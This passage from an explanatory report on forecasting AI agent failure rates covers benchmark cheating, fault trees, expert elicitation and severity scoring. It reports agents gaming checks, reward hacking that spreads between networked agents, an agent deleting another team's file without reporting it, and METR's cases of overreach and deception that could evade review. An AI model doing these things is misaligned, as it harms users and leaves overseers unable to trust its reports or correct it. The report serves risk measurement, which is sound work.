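To test whether such estimates hold for new queries, Angell and colleagues measured 30% of the reworded requests and predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most original requests probably had versions in both groups, which makes the task easier than forecasting a real deployment. They also used the measured distribution without extending its tail, so a forecast for a much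 larger deployment would still need something like the Gumbel-tail method.

Neither team ran an agent on a long task. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, but for a coding agent the forecaster would also have to simulate how files and databases respond to each action. The method also requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. The invented company can still use the basic idea by rerunning a varied set of past tasks many times in a copy of its systems, with several wordings of each task.

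### Why a rate from constructed scenarios is not a field rate

Using published test results costs a company much less than running its own 20,000 tasks. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats when it passes a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%.

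In one scenario close to the invented company's failure mode, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

It would be a mistake to multiply these rates by a company's workload. At 4.1%, the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the invented company would expect 2,050 cases of cheating in 50,000 tasks. But a scenario can measure cheating only if it gives the agent a way to cheat, and many ordinary tasks may offer none. The rate in real use is roughly

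share of tasks that offer the opportunity × chance of failure when it arises

A benchmark estimates only the second factor. Suppose the company's agent failed in 4.1% of situations like the one with the shared files. The company would expect about 4 failures a year if such a situation came up in 1 task in 500, and 0.4 if it came up in 1 task in 5,000. It would have to use its own logs to find how often these situations come up, because the benchmark doesn't measure that.

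Averaging is also a problem because it gives each of the 25 scenarios equal weight, however common or rare it is in practice. Having so few scenarios helps explain why Faisal reports an interval as wide as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The tracker is better suited to choosing between models with very different scores than to forecasting how many failures either would cause.

Instructions also affect failure rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Listing the forbidden behaviours and threatening automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Models may also act differently if they detect that they are being tested.

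Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the ordinary instructions, whereas an earlier audit had found it in 3.4%. Differences in models, tasks and detection methods may each explain part of that gap. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants known opportunities to cheat so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases that its software never flagged.

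The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists 67 cases in 475 runs for GPT-5.4, or 14.1%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the true rate is twice the measured one, and a Poisson interval doesn't account for that error. False alarms can distort the estimated rate of a rare failure even more. If the invented company's reviewers wrongly flagged 1 harmless task in 1,000, they would report 20 false deletions alongside the 2 real ones.

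### Clustered failures

The Poisson interval and the rule of three both assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. There is now strong evidence against this for agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

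Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

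Neighbours also shared a problem, so the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove by itself that agents copied each other. Vaid's more controlled experiments are stronger evidence of copying. When the shared record of teammates' work contained one cheat marked as accepted, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% with no cheat in the record. Marking a cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

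Copying both raises the failure rate and clusters the failures. A company that tests its agents one at a time could measure a rate like Vaid's 7% and then see a much higher one once the agents share their work. The size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown, because Vaid planted the first cheater in most experiments and every task had a faulty test. The effect also seems to depend on what agents share. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, earlier exposure to a cheat made little difference on a new problem (39% against 32%).

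Vaid's most instructive result for the interval may be that none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem (an agent counts once for each round). The rule of three would put the upper bound on the cheating rate at about 1 in 1,000. Yet up to 30% of agents had cheated on the first problem, with the same kind of network and the same model. All 3,055 results came from one problem, so they are strong evidence about that problem but weak evidence about the next one.

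Repeated runs of the same test may also not be independent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, which puts an upper bound of 3.6% on its cheating rate if the runs were independent. But Vaid's usual set of 84 runs consisted of 14 problems with six attempts at each. If the attempts at a problem always turned out alike, the 84 runs would count as only 14 independent runs, and the upper bound would be about 20%.

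The invented company could make this mistake when it designs its test. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 is of a risky kind in which the agent deletes data 10% of the time, and that it never deletes data otherwise. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A test of 20,000 different tasks would include about 20 risky ones and produce about 2 deletions. Running 200 tasks 100 times each would also give 20,000 runs, but there would be an 82% chance that none of the tasks was risky and no deletions occurred. If one task was risky, the test would produce about 10 deletions and overstate the rate fivefold.

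Clustering would also make the company's estimate from its 2 deletions less certain. Suppose the company finds in its logs that both came from the same faulty script, which one task had saved and another had reused. It has then seen only one independent event, and the exact 95% interval for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.6. If deletions always come in pairs, the interval for the year's deletions widens from 0.6–18 to 0.13–28.

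With more failures, a forecaster can measure the clustering directly. Pan and colleagues use a quasi-Poisson model for the self-driving records, which keeps the estimated rate but multiplies the width of its interval by the square root of the measure of scatter. Pony AI's scatter of 3.0, for example, makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. Two failures are too few to measure scatter, so the invented company's forecaster has to check both logs for a shared script, password or instruction before treating the deletions as independent.

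## Estimating probabilities from expert judgement and causal models

The invented company's agent deleted data twice in 20,000 test tasks, both times in a copy of the company's systems. The tests didn't show whether backups would have restored live data, and the company has never permanently lost live data. Its 39% forecast therefore depends on an unmeasured assumption that one in ten deletions can't be reversed.

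Forecasters usually fill such gaps by breaking the failure into steps, measuring the steps that happen often enough, and asking experts to estimate the rest.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and if they are independent, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and the combined probability is 1 minus the chance that none of them occurs. An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches at each safeguard, which either holds or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both.

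For the invented company, the path to an unrecoverable deletion could have four steps, with these invented probabilities:

1. The agent has a reason to delete something and can reach live data. This happens in 1 task in 200, or 250 tasks a year.
2. It picks live data that nobody authorised it to delete. This happens 1 time in 10, which leaves 25 tasks.
3. The permission checks let the command through 1 time in 5, which leaves 5 deletions.
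4. The company fails to restore the data 1 time in 10, which leaves 0.5 unrecoverable deletions.

A fault tree can split the last step further. If there is a 5% chance that the agent also destroys the backup and an independent 5% chance that the backup was already damaged, an OR gate gives the chance that the backup is unusable as 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10%.

The steps reproduce the company's 99% and 39% forecasts but are easier to check. The company would find about 250 cases of step 1 in its logs each year, and its engineers can practise restoring backups without waiting for a real loss.

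Some experimental evidence suggests that agent failures require several conditions at once. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes 1,200 runs with five models that separately varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the agent's constraints and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents got out of control when their constraints were weakened and they were able to carry out an unsafe action. Neither condition alone had the same effect, and pressure made only a modest difference.

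### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a full procedure for building such models in December 2025. Murray and colleagues designed it mainly for modelling risks from people who use AI to cause harm, and they developed it using cyberattacks as the example.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which the researchers cut down by dropping unrealistic ones and favouring those with a history.
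2. **Build a model of each scenario.** Its parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This baseline comes from incident records and case studies, and an expert reviews it.
4. **Choose indicators of what the AI can do.** The researchers use benchmarks, because these are cheap and work for many models.
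5. **Estimate how AI changes each number.** For about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty, experts say what the number would be if that task were the hardest the AI could reliably do.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A simulation turns them into a range for the total harm.

Adding detail in step 2 makes each question narrower and easier to answer, but every extra split forces the modeller to name particular routes and leave others out. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

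For step 5, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises their own, and the organisers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting experts state that confidence themselves is meant to reduce overconfidence.

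Step 6 uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the network thousands of times. Each run draws one value for every uncertain number, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. All the values in a run come from the same expert, so one expert's pessimistic estimates for several steps stay together.

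Suppose three experts estimate that 5%, 10% and 15% of the invented company's deletions are unrecoverable. With 5 deletions expected a year, the chance of at least one unrecoverable deletion in a year is 22%, 39% and 53% respectively. A simulation would also vary the expected number of deletions, since the company's test results are compatible with anything from 0.6 to 18 a year.

### The study of AI-assisted cyberattacks

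*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. All nine concern people misusing AI, so they give no estimate of how often an AI agent goes wrong by itself.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required each of them to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all its estimates for implausible values.

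The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors together compounds these gaps, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree.

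With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm in the models was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI able to do every task in the two benchmarks would raise expected harm significantly further.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values that pull up an average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. Most of the seven increases also depend on the language model's estimates.

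The ranges generally widened as the assumed AI became more capable. In the human experts' ransomware estimates, a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. If people far from the group's average had consistently given wider ranges, the correlation between distance and width would have been close to 1. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

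When a language model serves as the expert, it estimates the risk of the same kind of system as itself, a further problem that Jackson and colleagues call circularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made some plain errors, such as predicting a smaller effect from an AI that could do a harder task, even though the instructions said this AI could also do all the easier ones.

Newer systems may well do better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well this carries over to conditional questions, meaning questions about what would follow if something happened. SaferAI's fifth step consists entirely of such questions.

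### From attackers to an agent's own failures

An agent can delete a database by mistake without any attacker being involved. The exposure comes from the tasks people give the agent, so most parts of SaferAI's model need to be replaced for this kind of accident.

| Model of an attack | Model of an agent's deletion, for the invented company |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers × attempts per attacker | 50,000 tasks × the share in which the agent could delete live data |
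| Chance that each step of the attack succeeds | Chances that the agent picks the wrong data, the checks miss it and the backups fail |
| Damage per successful attack | Loss per unrecoverable deletion |
| Harm without AI | Deletions by the company's engineers, or by its previous agent |
| Benchmarks of hacking ability | Tests of how often the agent takes unsafe actions |

The fourth row is the most awkward because, as Murray and colleagues note, loss-of-control scenarios have no non-AI baseline in the usual sense. A company can still compare its agents with its engineers, since people also delete databases by mistake.

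Past frequencies of the agent's own failures stay useful until someone changes the agent or its tasks, because a mistaken agent isn't trying to get past the company's checks. In this respect these failures are easier to forecast than attacks, since attackers change their methods when a defence works. The exception is when an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions. The invented company counts the resulting deletions, so its model needs a separate branch for them, with exposure measured in attackers and attempts.

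Failure rates from tests may also need adjusting before they go into such a model. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which covers 102 safety evaluations and 22 incident reports, warns against treating a failure rate measured at one step limit as the chance of failure per attempt. An agent that can take 200 steps has more opportunities to try a forbidden action than one that must stop after 20, so the test rate could be too low if the company's agent works under a longer limit.

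Models built specifically for agents still depend on judgement. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) connects the ways an agent can fail with the risk that remains after controls. Its parameter values come from experts, and replacing them with measurements from real deployments is left for future work.

### Comparing, disputing and disproving numbers

Even when the inputs are this uncertain, a number can be more useful than a label such as "moderate". Touzet and colleagues argue for numbers partly because people can compare them across risks and check them against data. The cyber study adds that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

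Risk estimates can be compared only if they describe the same event in the same units. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modelling has no agreed structure, so two groups that model the same scenario may produce totals that are hard to compare. They also argue that models that produce different totals can still rank the same protection as most helpful, and that this may be enough for a decision.

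There is some direct evidence that people can dispute a model's probabilities. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. A false rating of "moderate" would be much harder to catch. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the researchers warn elsewhere that experts who see a finished model may anchor on its values.

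Forecasts of frequent failures are easier to test than forecasts of rare ones. Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues note, the catastrophes that many AI risk models describe have never happened. The invented company can check its deletion forecast against its own count. If the expected number of deletions really is 5 a year, the chance of 12 or more in a year is only about 0.5%, so a count of 12 would be strong evidence against the forecast. It would take many more years of records to disprove the 39% forecast for unrecoverable deletions.

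Estimates from expert judgement and causal models can still be inaccurate. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, by Srivastava and Sah (2026), contains a clear case of false precision. It sensibly calculates expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. They illustrate this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set the chance of harm at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at $500 million, then solve for the probability of failure, getting 0.98.

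But $440 million is the loss from one release, and the formula needs the average over many releases, most of which presumably lost nothing. A single loss isn't enough to estimate how often losses occur. The result is also sensitive to the largest possible loss. If that had been $480 million, the same calculation would give a failure probability of 102%.

### Steps that fail together

The hypothetical company's four-step model multiplies average probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of the 250 risky tasks have clear instructions and half have vague ones. With clear instructions, the agent picks the wrong data 2% of the time and the checks miss the error 2% of the time. With vague instructions, the figures are 18% and 38%, perhaps because the person approving the command is as confused as the agent.

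The averages are still 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, so the simple model still predicts 5 deletions a year. The true number is 8.6, almost all from the vague tasks, and the chance of an unrecoverable deletion rises from 39% to 58%.

A single action sometimes defeats two safeguards. In the PocketOS case, one API call removed both the database and its backups. A fault tree that multiplied the separate probabilities of losing each would have badly understated the risk of losing both.

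Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The cyber study addresses part of this problem by using estimates of each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded. A Bayesian network can also represent a common cause of several steps, such as vague instructions. If the cause is unknown, modelers can link the steps with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together.

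These corrections require an extra estimate for each link included between two uncertain numbers. Five numbers have 10 possible links, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in those extra estimates can defeat the purpose of adding them. It would make sense for the company to model only the one or two shared causes that its engineers can name, such as vague instructions or a password that also opens the backups.

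### The case against existential risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their complaint is that governments use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction to justify restricting what people do, and that nobody can justify the estimates themselves. They consider three possible justifications:

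- **Past observations.** These need a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have one in the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data they choose. Extinction caused by AI resembles nothing that has happened.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links the two. AI has no comparable theory.
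- **The forecaster's judgement.** In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

One argument is that a good track record doesn't justify trusting someone's forecasts of rare events, because it can't reveal whether they overestimate them. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a probability below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably that the other was better.

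One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer, in effect, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Someone who thinks inaction could be just as harmful has little reason to accept that.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to failures that recur. Deletions by coding agents have a reference class, because the company can look at its own logs and at similar agents elsewhere. The forecast also resolves within about a year. The hundred million forecasts are needed only because the imagined forecasters predict a wide mix of events, few of which are rare enough to expose the difference. For a single repeated failure, a company can count how often it happens. If someone claims that an agent fails in 1% of tasks and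 the true rate is one in a million, about 300 independent tasks without a failure would be enough to doubt the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones and accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

Some of the objection still applies. A company that has just switched to a new model has to choose whether to base its estimate on the old model's record, other companies' experience with the new one, or its own engineers' error rate, and the resulting estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The argument about track records is also stronger for rarer failures. A firm could learn within a few years whether it loses a database every year or every ten years, but it will never learn from its own history whether an agent would bankrupt it once in a thousand years or once in ten thousand.

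### How past estimates turned out

Estimates of the same risk can differ greatly, and it can take a long time to find out who was right, as the Space Shuttle shows. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

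Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights, about one in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure, but it is too short to tell whether the true average was 1 in 50 or 1 in 100.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so that rate implies about one melted core, but at least five have melted, including one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the study analysed two American plants and the world has many other designs. The three Fukushima cores melted in 2011 after the same tsunami knocked out their power, so a model that treated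 those reactors as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three melting.

The managers' figure and the reactor study's estimate were both too low, as one would expect from estimates that leave things out. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suspected that many current AI risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out some paths to a successful attack and probably underestimate rare but enormous losses.

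Forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress.

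One exception is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, which predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

These forecasts are about what AI can do, so they don't show whether anyone can predict how often it will fail. They matter for a risk model because harm depends on capability. SaferAI's method first estimates how much harm an AI of a given ability would enable and then, separately, how capable current AI is. If capabilities arrive a year early, the harm estimates can still be right, but any forecast that assumed a particular date will be wrong.

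## Rating severity and combining it with probability

The invented company expects 5 deletions a year, but it needs to know what a deletion costs before it can decide how much to spend on preventing them. Suppose a recoverable deletion costs $2,000, mostly in engineers' time, and an unrecoverable one costs $400,000 (both figures are invented).

### Ranks, amounts and distributions

A forecaster can state severity as a rank, an amount or a distribution. A rank, such as "high" or 4 out of 5, puts failures in order without showing how far apart they are. If one deletion is rated 2 and another 4, the second could be twice as bad or 200 times as bad. An amount, such as dollars lost or hours of outage, shows the size of the difference.

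A distribution gives the chance of each possible cost. For the invented company, 90% of deletions cost $2,000 and 10% cost $400,000. The average is $41,800, but no deletion costs exactly that amount.

A severity rating can also be a distribution over ranks. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks. If an expert put 70 points on "minor" and 5 on "catastrophic", a single rating of "minor" would leave out the expert's worry about catastrophe.

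### What three severity scales rate

The same failure can get very different ratings, depending on whether a scale rates what happened, what could have happened, or how much oversight it would have taken to stop the agent.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates the oversight needed in 44 cases where an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, selected the cases from its own tests and other organisations' reports. It grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Both scales have four tiers. At the bottom, the agent stays within the task's bounds. Further up, it gets round routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people's attempts to investigate it or shut it down.

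Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

These tiers can help a company decide how much monitoring it needs, but they don't measure loss. An agent that lied about a harmless shortcut could get a higher deception grade than one that openly wiped a customer database. An agent that wiped the database by mistake would not be in the catalogue.

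MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm that has reportedly happened. A language model reads the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and picks one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each type of harm. The tracker started with ten types, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, and now has thirteen. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the ratings, does not claim that a given level is equally bad for every type. Level 3 financial loss may be much less serious than level 3 physical harm.

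The levels are broad. In MIT FutureTech's version of the scale, the top level has to cover global economic collapse, so a financial loss below $10,000 is negligible and one between $10,000 and $1 million is minor. The invented company's $400,000 loss would count as minor even if it put the company out of business.

OWASP takes a third approach in AIVSS, its scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. AIVSS rates what could happen because of a weakness, whether or not anything has happened yet. It starts from a CVSS score, the software industry's standard rating of a security flaw from 0 to 10, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

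uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools and long-term memory. An assessor scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

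One of OWASP's worked examples is a development flaw that leaves agents' logs missing or wrong. The CVSS score is 5.3 and the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 2.96. Without mitigation, the final score is 8.3, which moves the flaw from the medium band to the high band.

The uplift also narrows the range of scores. In nine of OWASP's worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 5.3 to 9.4 and the final scores from 8.3 to 10.0. Seven of the nine are rated "critical", the top band, compared with three before the uplift. A company that scored its own agents this way might rate nearly everything critical.

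AIVSS scores also reflect more than severity. An agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session scores 9.7, while one tricked by malware into shutting down a city's water supply scores 9.2. The water case scores lower partly because the attacker needs trusted access to the local network. A forecaster's estimate of an attack's probability would normally already account for its difficulty, so multiplying that probability by an AIVSS score would count the difficulty twice.

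| | METR | MIT | OWASP's AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Oversight needed to catch or stop the agent | Harm that has reportedly happened | What could happen because of a weakness |
| Levels | Four tiers each for overreach and deception | Five levels for each type of harm | 0 to 10, in four bands |
| An accidental $400,000 deletion | Outside the catalogue | Minor financial loss | A score for the weakness behind it, whatever the loss |

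### How well reviewers agree on severity

A severity rating is of little use for settling a forecast if two careful people would rate the same incident differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm. Across the 100 pairs of ratings, their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which by the usual convention is only "fair" (0.21 to 0.40).

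Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The quadratic version squares the gap between the two ratings, so ratings of 1 and 4 count as nine times as much disagreement as ratings of 2 and 3. The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 means their disagreement, weighted this way, was 69% of the amount expected by chance.

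Simple percentages can make reviewers' agreement look much better than it is. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 cases and each call 10 serious, but only 4 cases are on both lists. They disagree about 12 cases and agree about 88. If each had picked 10 cases at random, they would disagree about 18 on average, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 − 12 ÷ 18, or 0.33. A company that looked only at the 88% could miss that its reviewers disagree about 12 of the 16 cases that at least one of them called serious.

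That would be a problem for any forecast with a severity threshold. Suppose the invented company had forecast "serious" deletions without defining the word. Each reviewer would find 0.5 a year on average, which gives a 39% chance of at least one, but only 40% of the deletions on one reviewer's list would also be on the other's. For the same agent behavior, the chance of at least one serious deletion in a year would be 18% if both reviewers had to call it serious (0.2 expected) and 55% if either reviewer's opinion were enough (0.8 expected).

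Raters have much less room to disagree about the company's actual threshold, which is whether any data is still missing after 30 days. MIT's reviewers also had to work from incomplete public reports, whereas the company has its own logs. Ten incidents are also too few to estimate kappa precisely, especially since ratings of the same incident are related.

Replacing the reviewers with a language model solves only part of the problem. MIT found that several models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the reviewers' agreement was low, at 0.31, and a consensus reached after discussion is probably easier to match than one person's first impression. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time in MIT's repeated runs on the same incident, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A consistent model makes the outcome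 of a forecast repeatable, but it can also repeat the same mistake.

Early spot-checks of the tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents were rated one or two severity levels away from a human's rating. Mylius found these differences more often for harms described in words than for harms measured in numbers, so forecasters should set thresholds in dollars, hours or lost records where possible.

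### Expected loss

With severity as an amount, a forecaster can combine it with probability:

expected loss = P(failure) × E[severity given failure]

E[severity given failure] is the average loss among the cases where the failure happens. The invented company's agent deletes data in 1 task in 10,000, at an average cost of $41,800, so the expected loss is $4.18 per task, or $209,000 over a year of 50,000 tasks. The yearly figure has to use the expected number of deletions, which is five, because multiplying $41,800 by the 99% chance of at least one deletion would leave out every deletion after the first.

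For comparison, suppose the agent also makes 5,000 wrong file edits a year and each costs $20 to fix.

| Failure (invented figures) | Expected number a year | Loss from each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable deletion | 4.5 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Unrecoverable deletion | 0.5 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| All deletions | 5 | $41,800 on average | $209,000 |
| Wrong file edit | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 |

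Deletions cost about twice as much as wrong edits on average, but a single year's costs would rarely show that. Wrong edits cost close to $100,000 every year. In 61% of years there are no unrecoverable deletions, and deletions cost only about $9,000. In another 30% there is one, and deletions cost about $409,000. A company that budgeted from last year's costs would usually spend its money on preventing wrong edits.

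Unrecoverable deletions make up a tenth of all deletions and 96% of the loss, so the recorded average loss depends on how many of them the records include. If the company had records of 20 real deletions, there is a 12% chance that none would be unrecoverable, and the recorded average would then be $2,000. With two unrecoverable deletions it would be $41,800, and with four it would be $81,600.

Losses that are rarer still can matter as much. Suppose 1 deletion in 1,000 led to lawsuits and cost $40 million. The average loss would rise from $41,800 to about $81,400, but at 5 deletions a year, such a case would happen only about once in 200 years. Ten years of records would have a 95% chance of including no such case, and a company that estimated its expected loss from those records would miss about half of it.

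Pan and colleagues describe this kind of heavy-tailed severity as common for agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. A standard model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is (m ÷ x)^a. Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower a means large losses are more common. When a is above 1, the average loss is m × a ÷ (a − 1). If m is $2,000, the average is $6,000 when a is 1.5 and $22,000 when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing as more come in. An estimate of a from 20 losses is typically off by about a fifth, so the company could mistake 1.1 for 1.5.

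Forecasters can describe the bad years separately as well as reporting the average. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions two measures for this, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). The 95% VaR is the smallest loss that the company has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding in a year. For the invented company's deletions it is about $809,000, the cost of a year with two unrecoverable deletions. The 95% CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, here about $940,000. Both measures depend on the assumed losses as much as the average does, and neither would reflect a $40 million lawsuit that the forecaster had left out.

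### Measuring severity separately from frequency

An agent that often makes small mistakes can have the same expected loss as one that rarely makes severe mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

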